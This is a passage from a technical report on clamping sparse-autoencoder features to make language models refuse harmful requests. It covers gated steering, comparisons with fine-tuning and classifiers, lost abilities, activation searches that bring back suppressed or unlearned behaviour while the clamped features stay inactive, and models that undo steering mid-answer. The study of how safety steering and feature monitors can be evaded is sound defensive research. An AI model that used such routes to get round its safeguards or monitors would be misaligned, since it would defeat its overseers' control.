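| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% |

The remaining answers were safe without being refusals. CorrSteer-A, an earlier method, selects features that correlate with the model's refusals, so it has few examples to use in a model that almost never refuses. The method of O'Brien and colleagues may be similarly limited here. It reduced harmful answers partly by garbling them, and it slightly lowered the refusal rate. These results don't show that it would fail on a model with refusal training, the kind it was designed for.

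In REINS, suppression alone turned many harmful answers into safe ones that weren't explicit refusals, while strengthening refusal features alone produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. Combining the two lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 40 to 35 percent and raised a measure of unintended changes to the model's other outputs from 0 to 26 percent. Because the suppressed features depend on the beginning of the answer, the method might also miss harmful content that appears only later.

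### Clamping only when a prompt looks harmful

Most of the drawbacks come from steering on harmless prompts. Conditional steering avoids this by checking the prompt first and intervening only if it looks harmful. The "gate" in the table above is such a check.

The gate in REINS averages the features' activations over the prompt and turns REINS on if the cosine similarity between that average and a pattern computed from harmful and ordinary prompts exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that only a small, fixed share of ordinary prompts in a calibration set would trigger REINS. With the gate, unintended changes fell from 26 to 0.1 percent, while the rate of harmful answers barely rose. But the researchers wrote the harmful prompts to fool the model, not the gate, so these figures don't measure how well the gate would resist someone trying to get past it.

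O'Brien and colleagues clamped their feature only on prompts that a separate classifier, the same one that counted refusals on WildGuard, flagged as unsafe. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose by about 28 points, compared with 38 when the feature was clamped on every prompt, but the damage to the model's other abilities was much smaller. The ten-point difference came from unsafe prompts that the classifier missed.

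These numbers give a rough estimate of how many it caught. Let r be the share of unsafe prompts that it flagged, and assume that the flagged prompts were no easier or harder to refuse than the others:

r × 96.0 + (1 − r) × 58.3 = 85.9

This gives r ≈ 0.73. If the system had blocked every flagged prompt, it would have refused 0.73 × 100 + 0.27 × 58.3, or about 89 percent, of the unsafe prompts. The clamp therefore adds no protection beyond what the classifier could provide alone. It may do better on false alarms, since a steered model may still answer a harmless prompt that a filter would block. But the higher clamp refused 68 percent of safe WildGuard prompts, so this advantage would be small at that strength.

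A conditional defense therefore depends on the accuracy of its detector. If the detector misses a harmful prompt, the prompt reaches the unprotected model, and if it flags a harmless one, the user gets an answer from the impaired model. False alarms would also be more common for a nurse asking about overdoses or a security researcher asking about malware than for someone asking for a recipe. The first turns of a multi-turn attack such as Crescendo contain little for the detector to flag, and O'Brien and colleagues note that jailbreaks can fool such classifiers too. They suggest steering only on prompts about which the classifier is uncertain.

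O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a refusal feature could serve as its own detector of harmful requests. They multiplied the feature's natural value instead of fixing it, so that the intervention would be strong only where the feature was already active. Multiplying by 100 slightly increased refusals of safe prompts and left the model's abilities intact, but MMLU accuracy fell sharply when the factor exceeded 500. The feature is apparently active at low levels even on ordinary exam questions, so its activation can't be used to determine when the model should refuse.

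### Comparison with training, prompting and classifiers

Assogba and colleagues also compared CC-Delta with four defenses that don't steer the model. One was a short reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly. Two others fine-tune the model. Latent adversarial training pushes the model's activations toward harmful answers while training it to stay safe, and Circuit Breakers makes its representations of harmful content differ as much as possible from the original ones. The last was OpenAI's Moderation API, an external classifier that blocks prompts it judges harmful. The table gives the safety scores on the twelve fixed attacks, with CC-Delta and the dense vector at the strongest settings that lowered no measure of ability by more than ten points.

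| Defense | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 56.2 | 67.5 | 53.3 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 | 70.5 | 74.1 | 70.4 |
| Dense vector | 60.4 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Reminder | 60.1 | 63.8 | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 79.5 |
| Circuit Breakers | 83.2 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| Classifier on prompts | 82.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 78.9 |

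CC-Delta outperformed the reminder in three models but did worse in Llama, where the reminder barely reduced ability. Because developers can easily add a reminder, a dictionary-based defense should clearly outperform one, but CC-Delta led by at most seven points at this level of ability loss.

Latent adversarial training made every model safer than CC-Delta did, but it often greatly reduced the models' abilities. Llama's instruction-following score fell from 85 to 17 percent. In Qwen, training was both safer and less damaging than CC-Delta, with an average loss of 1.7 points across the three abilities compared with 5.3. Developers can adjust the strength of steering at any time, but they can change a fine-tuned model's trade-off between safety and ability only by training it again. The training methods had about twice as much data as the others.

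The researchers probably judge Circuit Breakers too harshly. They report that it nearly destroyed fluency in three of the models, but they measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, which the method is meant to disrupt. MMLU scores barely changed, although instruction following fell by 19 points in the smaller Gemma model and 46 in the larger one.

The external classifier outperformed CC-Delta in every model at this level of ability loss. It can't lower the model's abilities, because it doesn't change the model. But the comparison doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the classifier would block.

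CC-Delta could reach higher safety scores than the classifier, but only by losing more ability. This trade-off was clearest against PAIR, an attack that rewrote each request up to twenty times in response to the model's answers. PAIR lowered the safety scores of the undefended models to 17 to 22, and the classifier raised them to 36 to 39. When CC-Delta could lose at most ten points on any ability, it reached only 25 to 36. When it could lose up to 25 points, it reached 63 to 68 in three of the models, but only 34 in Gemma 2 9B.

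Assogba and colleagues see the two kinds of defense as complementary. Based on these results, a developer who can accept only a small loss in the model's ability should start with the classifier, and steering would be most useful for the attacks that get past it.

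## Lost abilities, rerouting and self-correction under clamping

The refusal clamps on Phi-3 Mini removed much of the model's mathematical ability and general knowledge, although it never refused a test question. Before relying on a clamp for safety, a developer needs to know what causes such losses and whether the suppressed behavior stays suppressed. Research from 2026 found that a clamped model can still produce the behavior through parts of its activations that the clamp doesn't control, and that a large model sometimes abandons steered text partway through an answer.

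### The philosophy control

To test whether making the model safer had caused the losses, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy. Phi-3 Mini then brought up philosophy regardless of the question, and its benchmark scores fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. One answer claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, which first appeared 30 years after his death. The researchers concluded that the losses come from feature steering in general.

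The philosophy feature is an imperfect control because it was among the features active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and clamping it also changed refusal rates. In the screening test, refusals of safe prompts rose from 6 to 30 percent, while refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 57.5 to 34 percent. The classifier may have counted some philosophical digressions as refusals. Several randomly chosen features would have made a better comparison, but one feature unrelated to safety is enough to show that the losses don't require clamping a safety feature.

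The wrong answers give some hints about what the clamp damages. With the refusal feature clamped, MMLU scores fell in every category, including mathematics, and the model chose answer C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers were spread about evenly. If a fixed preference for C were the only reason that the higher clamp cut accuracy from 68.8 to 36 percent, the model would have to pick C without regard to the question a share s of the time, where

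0.25 · s + 0.688 · (1 − s) = 0.36

This gives s ≈ 0.75. The bias might therefore account for much of the drop without any loss of knowledge, but it can't explain the similar drop on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number instead of choosing a letter.

### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the added vector is too large for the later layers. Most current language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. In the invented example from the start of this report, a clamp changed the activation (6, 2, 3) to (6, 8, 11). The clamp left the first coordinate at 6 but increased the vector's length from 7 to 14.9, so the coordinate's rescaled value fell by more than half, from 0.86 to 0.40.

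Overlap between features could also do damage. Dictionary directions are not exactly perpendicular, so clamping feature i changes the input to the encoder of any other feature j by

(c − f_i) · (w_j · d_i)

If the clamp adds 10 along d_i and the overlap w_j · d_i is 0.3, the input to feature j rises by 3, which may be enough to activate it even if it is unrelated to the text. Later layers don't use the dictionary's encoder, but they may read directions that overlap with d_i in the same way.

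The clamp also activates a feature on tokens where it is normally inactive. For example, a refusal feature held at the same high value on every token in the middle of a sum is a combination that didn't occur in training, so the later layers may handle it badly even if the added vector is small.

Finally, the dictionary introduces errors, which could explain the lost abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested this explanation more directly than the others, by running Phi-3 Mini on the dictionary's reconstruction without a clamp. MMLU accuracy fell by only about two points, and GSM8K accuracy rose by three. Their steering experiments also added the error term back, so poor reconstruction can't account for the losses in their study.

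The evidence on the size of the push is mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics scores held up under weak refusal clamps and collapsed under strong ones. Anthropic's 2024 study of steering against social bias also found a moderate range of strengths that left the model's abilities largely intact. But all the explanations except dictionary error predict that damage grows with strength. The direction of the push evidently matters too, since features clamped to the same value do very different amounts of harm. At one strong setting, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 54 percent with one refusal feature and 0.2 percent with the other, compared with 69 percent normally.

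O'Brien and colleagues came close to testing whether the damage comes from activating the feature in unusual places when they multiplied its natural activation. Multiplying adds nothing where the feature is silent, so the damage they saw at large factors doesn't require activity on new tokens. But a multiplier in the hundreds also pushes activations far above normal, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unusual places from the effect of unusual size. The researchers also didn't measure overlap, and they leave the mechanism open.

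A further experiment would isolate the effect of size by adding a random vector of the same length on the same tokens. Another would isolate interference by clamping several features with equal strength but different overlap with the rest of the dictionary.

A developer can't yet predict how much a clamp will damage a model's abilities from the feature's label or the clamp's strength, and has to test each feature on several abilities. The Phi-3 Mini clamp would look like a success if it were tested only for safety. Lost abilities can themselves be a safety problem, since a clamped model that invents facts about Turing may also invent facts about a medicine.

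### Behavior that returns while the clamp is on

A clamp that passes these tests may still block only the usual way of producing a behavior. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) took cases where the original model showed the behavior and the clamped model did not. With the clamp still on, they searched for a small change to the activations that would bring the behavior back while keeping the clamped features close to their fixed values. The behavior did not return without this search, which requires full access to the model's internals.

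In one test, a simple classifier read a category from the model's activations, and the researchers set that category's features to zero so that the classifier missed it. The search restored the correct reading in 75 percent of cases on average, while the zeroed features stayed almost entirely inactive. Another test used GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, on sentences where it must work out which of two people received something. For example, it should continue "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to" with "Anna". Clamping the relevant features made the model prefer the wrong name on 37 prompts, and the search restored the right one on all 37.

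The third test concerned unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The researchers clamped biology features and asked multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices. The clamp changed 91 answers from right to wrong, and the search restored 90 of them without measurably moving the clamped features. The paper describes the models in this test and the classifier test only as "Gemma-scale".

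These numbers are less impressive than they look, because each question can supply up to 24 answers and the 91 cases could therefore come from as few as four questions. The search also targeted the correct answer. A small push toward the letter B can make a model choose B whether or not it can still access the knowledge behind the answer. Searching for a wrong answer under the same limits would show how much this matters. If wrong answers were just as easy to produce, the test would be evidence that outputs are easy to steer, but little evidence that the knowledge survived.

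A small test of a refusal clamp on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model had a similar outcome. The researchers traced the returning behavior mainly to the error term, but they used only 24 prompts. Their detector looked only for phrases that typically open a refusal, so some answers it counted as recovered may have been garbled or useless.

### How the error term can carry a behavior

Because researchers usually add the error term back unchanged, a clamp has no control over anything it contains.

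Suppose, in an invented example, that the residual stream has three dimensions and the dictionary has two features, one for the first coordinate and one for the third. No feature covers the second coordinate. For the activation x = (4, 1, 3), the reconstruction is (4, 0, 3) and the error term is (0, 1, 0). Suppose also that later layers produce some unwanted behavior whenever

score = x₁ + 3 · x₂

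is greater than 5. Here the score is 4 + 3 = 7, so the behavior appears. Clamping the first feature to zero and adding back the error term gives

x′ = (0, 0, 3) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 3)

The score is now 3, and the behavior is gone. But if something raises the second coordinate from 1 to 2, the score becomes 0 + 3 · 2 = 6 and the behavior returns. The first feature is still 0 and the other is still 3, because the whole change is in the error term, so someone watching only the features can't see it.

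The example also shows how a clamp could fail without a deliberate search. If another input had an error term of (0, 2, 0) from the start, its score after clamping would be 6, and the clamp would never have worked on it. Cui and colleagues' study design excluded such cases because it started with successful clamps, so their results don't show how often ordinary inputs get around a clamp this way.

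In a check on six of the biology answers, the smallest nonzero change the researchers allowed restored none, a larger one restored four, and one twice as large as that restored all six. A model's activations would have to shift far enough in the right direction, which is unlikely to happen by accident on most inputs but easier for someone who can search for such a shift.

The clamped feature's reading isn't evidence that the behavior is off, because the clamp fixes that reading, so the model's answers need to be checked separately. Clamping more features doesn't reach the error term, and in the refusal test the output degraded as the researchers added features. REINS probably also leaves the error term unchanged, since Ding and colleagues make all their changes through dictionary features.

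Cui and colleagues suggest monitoring the error term, constraining several layers together, or training the intervention to withstand this kind of recovery. A cruder option is to discard the error term. The reconstruction test on Phi-3 Mini suggests that this might reduce the model's abilities only slightly, at least with a good dictionary. A search could then no longer use the error term, but it could still use the features that the developer left free, and the paper doesn't test this.

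### Starting over in the middle of an answer

In the experiments so far, a change from outside the model undid the clamp. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can also recover on its own. They asked five open models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them toward an unrelated feature, such as one for culinary terms. Instead of clamping the feature, they added a fixed amount of its direction to the activations at each token of the answer. They set that amount for each feature so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

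In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

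Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4 percent of about 4,900 steered answers. The second attempt was better in about half of those, so the model successfully corrected itself in 3.8 percent of answers. The rate was below 1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and in the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. Without steering, none of the models started over in any of 7,892 answers. The effect doesn't depend on a dictionary, because steering the 70B model with vectors computed from random Wikipedia titles produced a similar rate of 3.6 percent.

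The comparison includes only one large model, so it doesn't establish that larger models resist steering more. The researchers say they can't separate size from architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model at an earlier layer than the one its dictionary was trained on, because this gave clearer results, but used matching layers for the other models. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers in which the model can compensate. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the figures would miss a smaller model that drifted back to the question without comment.

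### What the model notices

A model could start over because it detects the disturbance in its activations or because it reads its own off-topic text. The researchers tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B the opening of a steered answer and having it continue with the steering off. It started over in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for steered answers to the same questions. About 95 percent of its corrections were improvements, compared with about 50 percent under steering. Reading the text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes both the restart and the recovery less likely. The self-criticism that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote under the hatred clamp could have been such a correction.

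McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the restarts. They compared correct question-answer pairs with mismatched ones, in which the answer belonged to a different question, and found 26 features that responded differently to the two. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Zeroing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2 percent, which could differ from the normal 3.8 percent by chance.

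The 26 features seem to contribute to self-correction, but they don't form a clean detector of off-topic answers. Only 14 were significantly more active on mismatched answers. Their labels include hesitation in speech, the assistant sticking to an incorrect position, and transitions in technical definitions. On 20 new questions, zeroing the features that were more active on off-topic answers reduced self-correction, but so did zeroing the others. With about 240 answers per condition, that check compared roughly 12 corrected answers with 7 to 9, too few to draw a firm conclusion. Most self-correction also persisted in the main experiment, so it must depend largely on something else.

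The researchers think the harder question is how the model stays on topic after it has started over, with the steering still active. They scored continuations for relevance in 447 successful corrections:

| Text under steering | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Continuation with no helpful text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation after ordinary on-topic text of the same length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

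On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement, and the researchers suggest that the model's own correction may involve additional mechanisms. Selection could also explain some of the remaining gap. The 447 cases were included because the correction had succeeded, so the text after it was bound to score well. The continuations in the second row were not filtered this way.

### Steering that the model corrects

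Self-correction could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also undo a developer's safety steering. McKenzie and colleagues note that the model cannot distinguish the two. A rate of 3.8 percent would mean about 380 corrected answers in every 10,000, too many for a safeguard meant to work every time.

That figure may not apply to safety features, which the researchers did not test. They chose features with concrete labels because models have trouble recognizing abstract steering as abnormal. A passage about cooking is obviously out of place in an answer about closets, but a refusal is a normal response to a harmful request, so the model has less reason to correct it. A refusal of a harmless request would be easier to notice, so self-correction might reduce the over-refusal that clamps cause.

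Instructions can greatly increase self-correction. With an added sentence telling it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama 3.3 70B started over in 31.7 percent of answers, and successful self-corrections rose to 14.8 percent. A developer might put such a sentence in a system prompt for other reasons and unknowingly weaken a steering-based safeguard. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it start over more often, but its second attempts were no more likely to be improvements.

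Self-correction was most common when the steering strength was slightly below the level at which first attempts scored 30. With weaker steering there was little to correct, and stronger steering led to repetitive text from which the model rarely recovered. A developer who lowers the strength of a clamp to preserve the model's abilities may therefore move it into the range where self-correction is most common. Tests of the clamp have to cover complete answers, because a test of only the opening words would record the steered start and miss the restart.

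## What clamping shows about a feature's causal role

A successful clamp shows that pushing a model's activations in one direction changes what the model writes. Researchers usually want to know more, such as whether the model relies on the feature when it flatters a user or refuses a request without intervention. Clamping alone can't settle this, because it may produce the behavior through a mechanism the model never uses otherwise, and the model may have several other mechanisms for the same behavior.

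### Five claims of increasing strength

The table lists claims a researcher might make about a feature, from weakest to strongest, with an experiment that would support each.

| Claim | Supporting experiment |
|---|---|
| The feature's direction can change the behavior | Raise the feature on prompts where the behavior is normally absent, and count how often it appears over many answers |
| It changes this behavior specifically | Push equally hard along random features, and test the model's other abilities |
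| The model uses the feature in ordinary operation | Find inputs on which the model shows the behavior by itself, and remove only the feature's natural activation |
| The behavior needs the feature | Remove the feature on many kinds of input, and search for ways the behavior can still appear |
| The feature is the mechanism, or part of it | Trace what activates the feature and which later parts of the model respond to it, then predict the behavior on new inputs from those links |

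A feature is sufficient for a behavior if raising it produces the behavior, and necessary if the behavior can't occur without it. It is specific if changing it affects that behavior and little else. A feature can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a feature the model needs to write fluent English is necessary for lying in English but not specific to lying.

Most of the Claude 3 Sonnet clamps support only the weakest causal claim. OpenAI's toxic persona experiments support a stronger one, because the researchers raised the feature in an aligned model and also lowered it in copies that were already misaligned. Cui and colleagues brought suppressed behaviors back while the clamped features stayed off, so those features can't have been strictly necessary for the behaviors.

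### Strong clamps and ordinary use

An invented example shows how a feature can be sufficient under a strong clamp and almost irrelevant otherwise. Suppose that the later layers produce some harmful behavior whenever

score = 0.5 · f + z

is greater than 4. Here f is the feature's activation, and z is the combined contribution of everything else in the model. On ordinary text, f never exceeds 2, so the feature adds at most 1 to the score.

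In a model where a harmful behavior appears when the score z + 0.5f exceeds 4, f is the feature's activation, which normally reaches at most 2, and z is the contribution from everything else. In ordinary operation, the feature can change the outcome only when z lies between 3 and 4. Clamping f to five times its maximum, or 10, adds 5 to the score, so the behavior appears even on a harmless input with z = 0, and an observer would conclude that the feature controls it. But on an input where the model misbehaves without clamping, with z = 5 and f = 1, setting the feature to zero lowers the score only from 5.5 to 5, and the behavior remains.

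Templeton and colleagues suspected that their clamps had to be so strong because each one raised a feature without the features that usually activate with it. If so, raising the whole group together should produce the effect at ordinary strengths. Researchers could test this by copying the group's activations from an input that shows the behavior into one that doesn't. Because the model reaches each of those values by itself, seeing the behavior would be much better evidence of the features' ordinary role than any clamp at five times the maximum activation.

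Ablation only removes activation that is already there, so it avoids the problem of forcing a feature on. If ablating a feature doesn't change the behavior, the model may not use the feature, or it may use it along with others that can take over. To find out which is true, researchers have to ablate the suspected backups as well, as Prakash and colleagues did for refusal.

### Random features as a control

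Any large enough change to a model's activations alters its output. To find out how much of an effect is specific to the chosen feature, researchers can make a change of the same size with a randomly picked feature and compare the results.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for three small chat models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and used refusal as a test case. They followed O'Brien and colleagues in looking for features active during a refusal, then tested the candidates and kept the most effective one. They added a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model responded to safe and unsafe prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that Qwen3-4B refused on XSTest and on a mixed set of ordinary and harmful instructions.

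| Prompts | No steering | Random feature | Target feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 69% | 2% | 95% |
| XSTest, safe | 3% | 3% | 52% |
| Mixed set, unsafe | 76% | 1% | 93% |
| Mixed set, safe | 1% | 4% | 29% |

Clamping the target feature made refusals more common, while clamping a random feature almost eliminated them. This is good evidence that the target feature caused the rise in refusals, since disturbance in general reduced them. Comparing the target feature only with the random one can overstate the size of the effect, though. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the target feature's refusal rate is 93 points above the random feature's but only 26 points above the unsteered model's.

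The feature was less effective on WildGuard, where it raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 41 to 55 percent. It also isn't specific to harmful requests, since steering with it narrowed the gap between the model's refusal rates on unsafe and safe XSTest prompts from 65 points to 43. The comparison also slightly favors the target feature, because He and colleagues chose it as the best of several candidates. A stricter control would take the best of an equal number of random features.

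The near-zero refusal rate under the random feature is hard to interpret. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and they didn't check whether the answers made sense. The random feature could have made the model either comply with harmful requests or write nonsense, which would also count as not refusing. The researchers describe the effect as indiscriminate disruption. At high strengths, the target feature also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to almost nothing, reversing its effect at lower strengths.

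If someone had steered this model with a feature labeled "deception" and reported only that refusals fell from 69 to 2 percent, readers would probably conclude that deception features can switch off safety training, even though a random feature has the same effect.

A missing random control matters most when the reported effect is a loss, such as fewer refusals, wrong answers or buggy code, because many different pushes can make a model worse. It matters less for Claude's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, which a random push is unlikely to produce. The scam email clamp lacked this control and needed it, even though the email's content was specific. The user had asked for a scam email, so any push that removed the refusal and left the text fluent might have produced one.

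In other experiments, such as Prakash and colleagues' test on Llama, changing random features left refusals intact. The outcome evidently depends on the model, the size of the change and whether researchers add or remove activation.

The difference between adding and removing features also affects how to build a control. Most random features are inactive on most tokens, so removing them changes very little. In one 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 27B, described below, removing a random set of features changed the activations by about a fourteenth as much as removing an equal number of chosen ones. A random control like this matches the number of features removed but not the size of the change, so it may exaggerate how special the chosen features are.

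### A matched comparison

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested the common argument for dictionaries that a few well-chosen features change behavior with less disturbance than dense steering. They removed groups of refusal-related features from open models and measured how often the models then gave harmful answers. They compared this with dense steering against refusal, under several conditions meant to make the comparison fair.

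They first adjusted the methods until both produced the same number of harmful answers, then compared the damage to the model. They also adjusted the methods to change the activation vectors by the same proportion of their length, then compared the model's behavior.

Matching the methods on the size of the change was not enough, because researchers often apply dense steering at every layer. In a simplified example where each method may change the activations by 0.3 in total, a method that works at one layer can use all of it there, but a method that spreads it evenly over 30 layers changes each by only 0.01. The researchers therefore added two baselines that acted only at the dictionary's layer. The first was dense, and the second was restricted to mixtures of the selected features' directions.

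The researchers counted an answer as harmful only if a safety classifier judged it unsafe and it passed an automatic coherence check based on length, word variety and repetition. A second classifier then judged whether the answer carried out the harmful request. The researchers also used tests of mathematics and general knowledge to measure lost abilities.

On Gemma 2 9B, dense steering and removing dictionary features tied when matched by behavior. When they were matched by size, removing dictionary features produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful answers than dense steering applied at every layer, but this difference disappeared when dense steering was applied at the same layer as the feature removal. The table gives the rates of coherent harmful answers.

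| Size of the change | Dictionary features removed | Dense, same layer | Dense, restricted to the features' directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| Medium | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| Large | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

Only the 0.7-point difference between the dictionary and the restricted baseline at the small size is too small to distinguish from chance. The second judge gave lower rates but ranked the methods in the same order. The restricted baseline provides the strongest evidence against treating individual features as the right units, because its direction lies entirely within the space those features span, and this single mixture of their directions had a larger effect than removing the features themselves.

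But this comparison doesn't settle whether the model uses the features. Removing a feature can only take away activation that is there, while dense steering can keep changing the activations after the model's own refusal signal is gone. Removal is therefore a weaker way to control the model but a cleaner test of how it normally works. Luo and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to measure how much each unit of change affects behavior. They also chose the features by their similarity to the dense refusal direction, so the dictionary had little chance to add anything the dense method had missed.

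The dictionary's advantage stayed large on two other models. At matched size, it produced 30 to 38 points more harmful answers than dense steering on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 2 27B, it reached 75 percent harmful answers with 98 percent of answers coherent, while the best dense setting reached 43 percent with 88 percent coherent and changed the activations more than twice as much. But on these models the researchers compared the dictionary only with the every-layer baseline, which had made the dictionary look better on Gemma 2 9B. They also compressed the 27B model to save memory, and it then solved only 12 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems even without steering, so these results don't show whether steering with the dictionary preserved the model's abilities.

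### What the extra checks caught

The coherence check made a large difference when the researchers removed very many features at once. Only 31 percent of Gemma 2 9B's answers were then coherent, and the safety classifier had labeled some of the nonsense as unsafe. One person read 30 of the incoherent answers labeled unsafe and found no meaningful harmful content in any. Of 30 answers labeled unsafe that passed the coherence check, 25 were harmful. The audit was small and that person knew its purpose, but the result is clear enough to justify the check.

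After the researchers removed one set of features from Gemma 2 2B, the first judge classified 48 percent of answers as harmful, while the second classified 0.8 percent as harmful. The judges roughly agreed about the same model under dense steering, at 42 and 36 percent. The answers after feature removal apparently resembled harmful compliance without doing what the user asked. At matched sizes, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems was also 44 to 50 percentage points lower after feature removal than under dense steering. If the researchers had used only the first judge and no ability test, they would have reported an effective intervention.

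A mathematics test was also the only measure that showed the damage from removing random features. Removing a large random set of features from Gemma 2 9B raised harmful answers only to about 1.5 percent and barely changed general knowledge, but lowered accuracy in mathematics from 70 to 38 percent. A random set can therefore be a good control for refusal and still seriously damage other abilities.

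Luo and colleagues found no single feature that refusal depended on. When they removed the top-ranked features one at a time, harmful answers never exceeded 4 percent and averaged below 0.2 percent. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, made Phi-3 Mini refuse nearly all unsafe prompts by raising one feature. The two studies used different models, but together their results suggest that raising one feature far enough can be sufficient to produce refusals even when no single feature is necessary for them.

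The researchers also compared the methods as defenses, by raising refusal features or adding a dense refusal direction on prompts for which Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers 91 percent of the time. Reducing harmful answers to 30 percent lowered mathematics accuracy by about 3 points with dense steering and about 19 with the dictionary. They conclude from this that dictionaries are more precise for removing a behavior and dense steering for adding one. The claim about removing a behavior conflicts with their own same-layer results on the same model.

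### AxBench and its critics

A broader comparison came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering and concept detection. They took 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using the automatic labels of features in Google's public dictionaries. For each concept, they steered the model while it followed an unrelated instruction, such as a request for advice. Another model rated how well the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text, each from 0 to 2. The overall score was

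score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so that an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any rating scores 0. A model that mentions the concept constantly and ignores the instruction gets nothing.

| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from examples | 0.543 |
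| Dense steering with a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature | 0.165 |

Dense steering beat the dictionary here, unlike in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison. Much of the difference may be due to the number of examples, because Wu and colleagues gave the dense method 144 per concept instead of a few.

The researchers also tested whether a feature's activation shows that a concept is present. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the labeled features scored 0.695 and dense directions scored 0.942. Using examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept raised the features' detection score to 0.917. The steering score fell slightly, to 0.157, which fits the distinction between input and output features.

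Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the dictionary's low scores. Both replies to the benchmark develop this point. Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the next word and outscored every other activation-steering method at one layer. At the other layer, they report reaching 90.7 percent of the best method's score, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA at that layer, and they reached about 87 percent of its score.

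*Steering LLMs?* replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature was labeled "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. With these labels, steering scored close to LoRA on several of the sites. Leaving out the step that tested a feature's effect on the output hardly changed the result, so knowing when a feature was active was enough to predict what steering with it would do. This is some of the best evidence that good labels carry causal information.

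Some of the improvement comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Easier concepts can't explain all of it, since steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. Steering still scored lower overall, and the researchers call it "controlled damage" that is less useful in a product than in research.

AxBench measures how useful a feature is for controlling a model, which is only indirect evidence about whether the model uses that feature. Prompting outperforms feature steering on AxBench because developers trained the model to follow prompts, and it would do so even if every feature accurately captured part of the model's computation.

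### From correlation to cause in five stages

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a procedure for establishing a feature's causal role. Researchers first write down what they expect to find and what would count as failure. They then extract candidate features, intervene on them, and repeat the tests with new wording and new examples. Finally, they measure how often the features would raise false alarms or miss errors if used to monitor a model.

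He tried this on GPT-2 Small with a task like the one Cui and colleagues used, in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift. The dictionary had features for particular names as recipients. Removing one of them reduced the correct name's lead, normally about 3.7, by an average of 0.67 on sentences where that name was the answer. It had almost no effect on other sentences. This is evidence that the feature's effect is specific and that the model ordinarily uses the feature, since the intervention only removed activation that occurred naturally.

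The features were not necessary, since the model still answered 98 percent of the prompts correctly with fifteen of them removed. Munigety infers that the model has redundant ways to reach the answer, but the test was weaker than removing fifteen features suggests. Each feature responds mainly to one name and the sentences used sixteen names, so only about one of the removed features matters for any given sentence.

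He also reports that more selective features, those that better distinguished a name as recipient from the same name as giver, tended to have weaker causal effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The two most selective features had the smallest effects, but the least selective one had the third smallest. The data are reason enough to avoid ranking features by selectivity, but they don't establish that selective features are worse.

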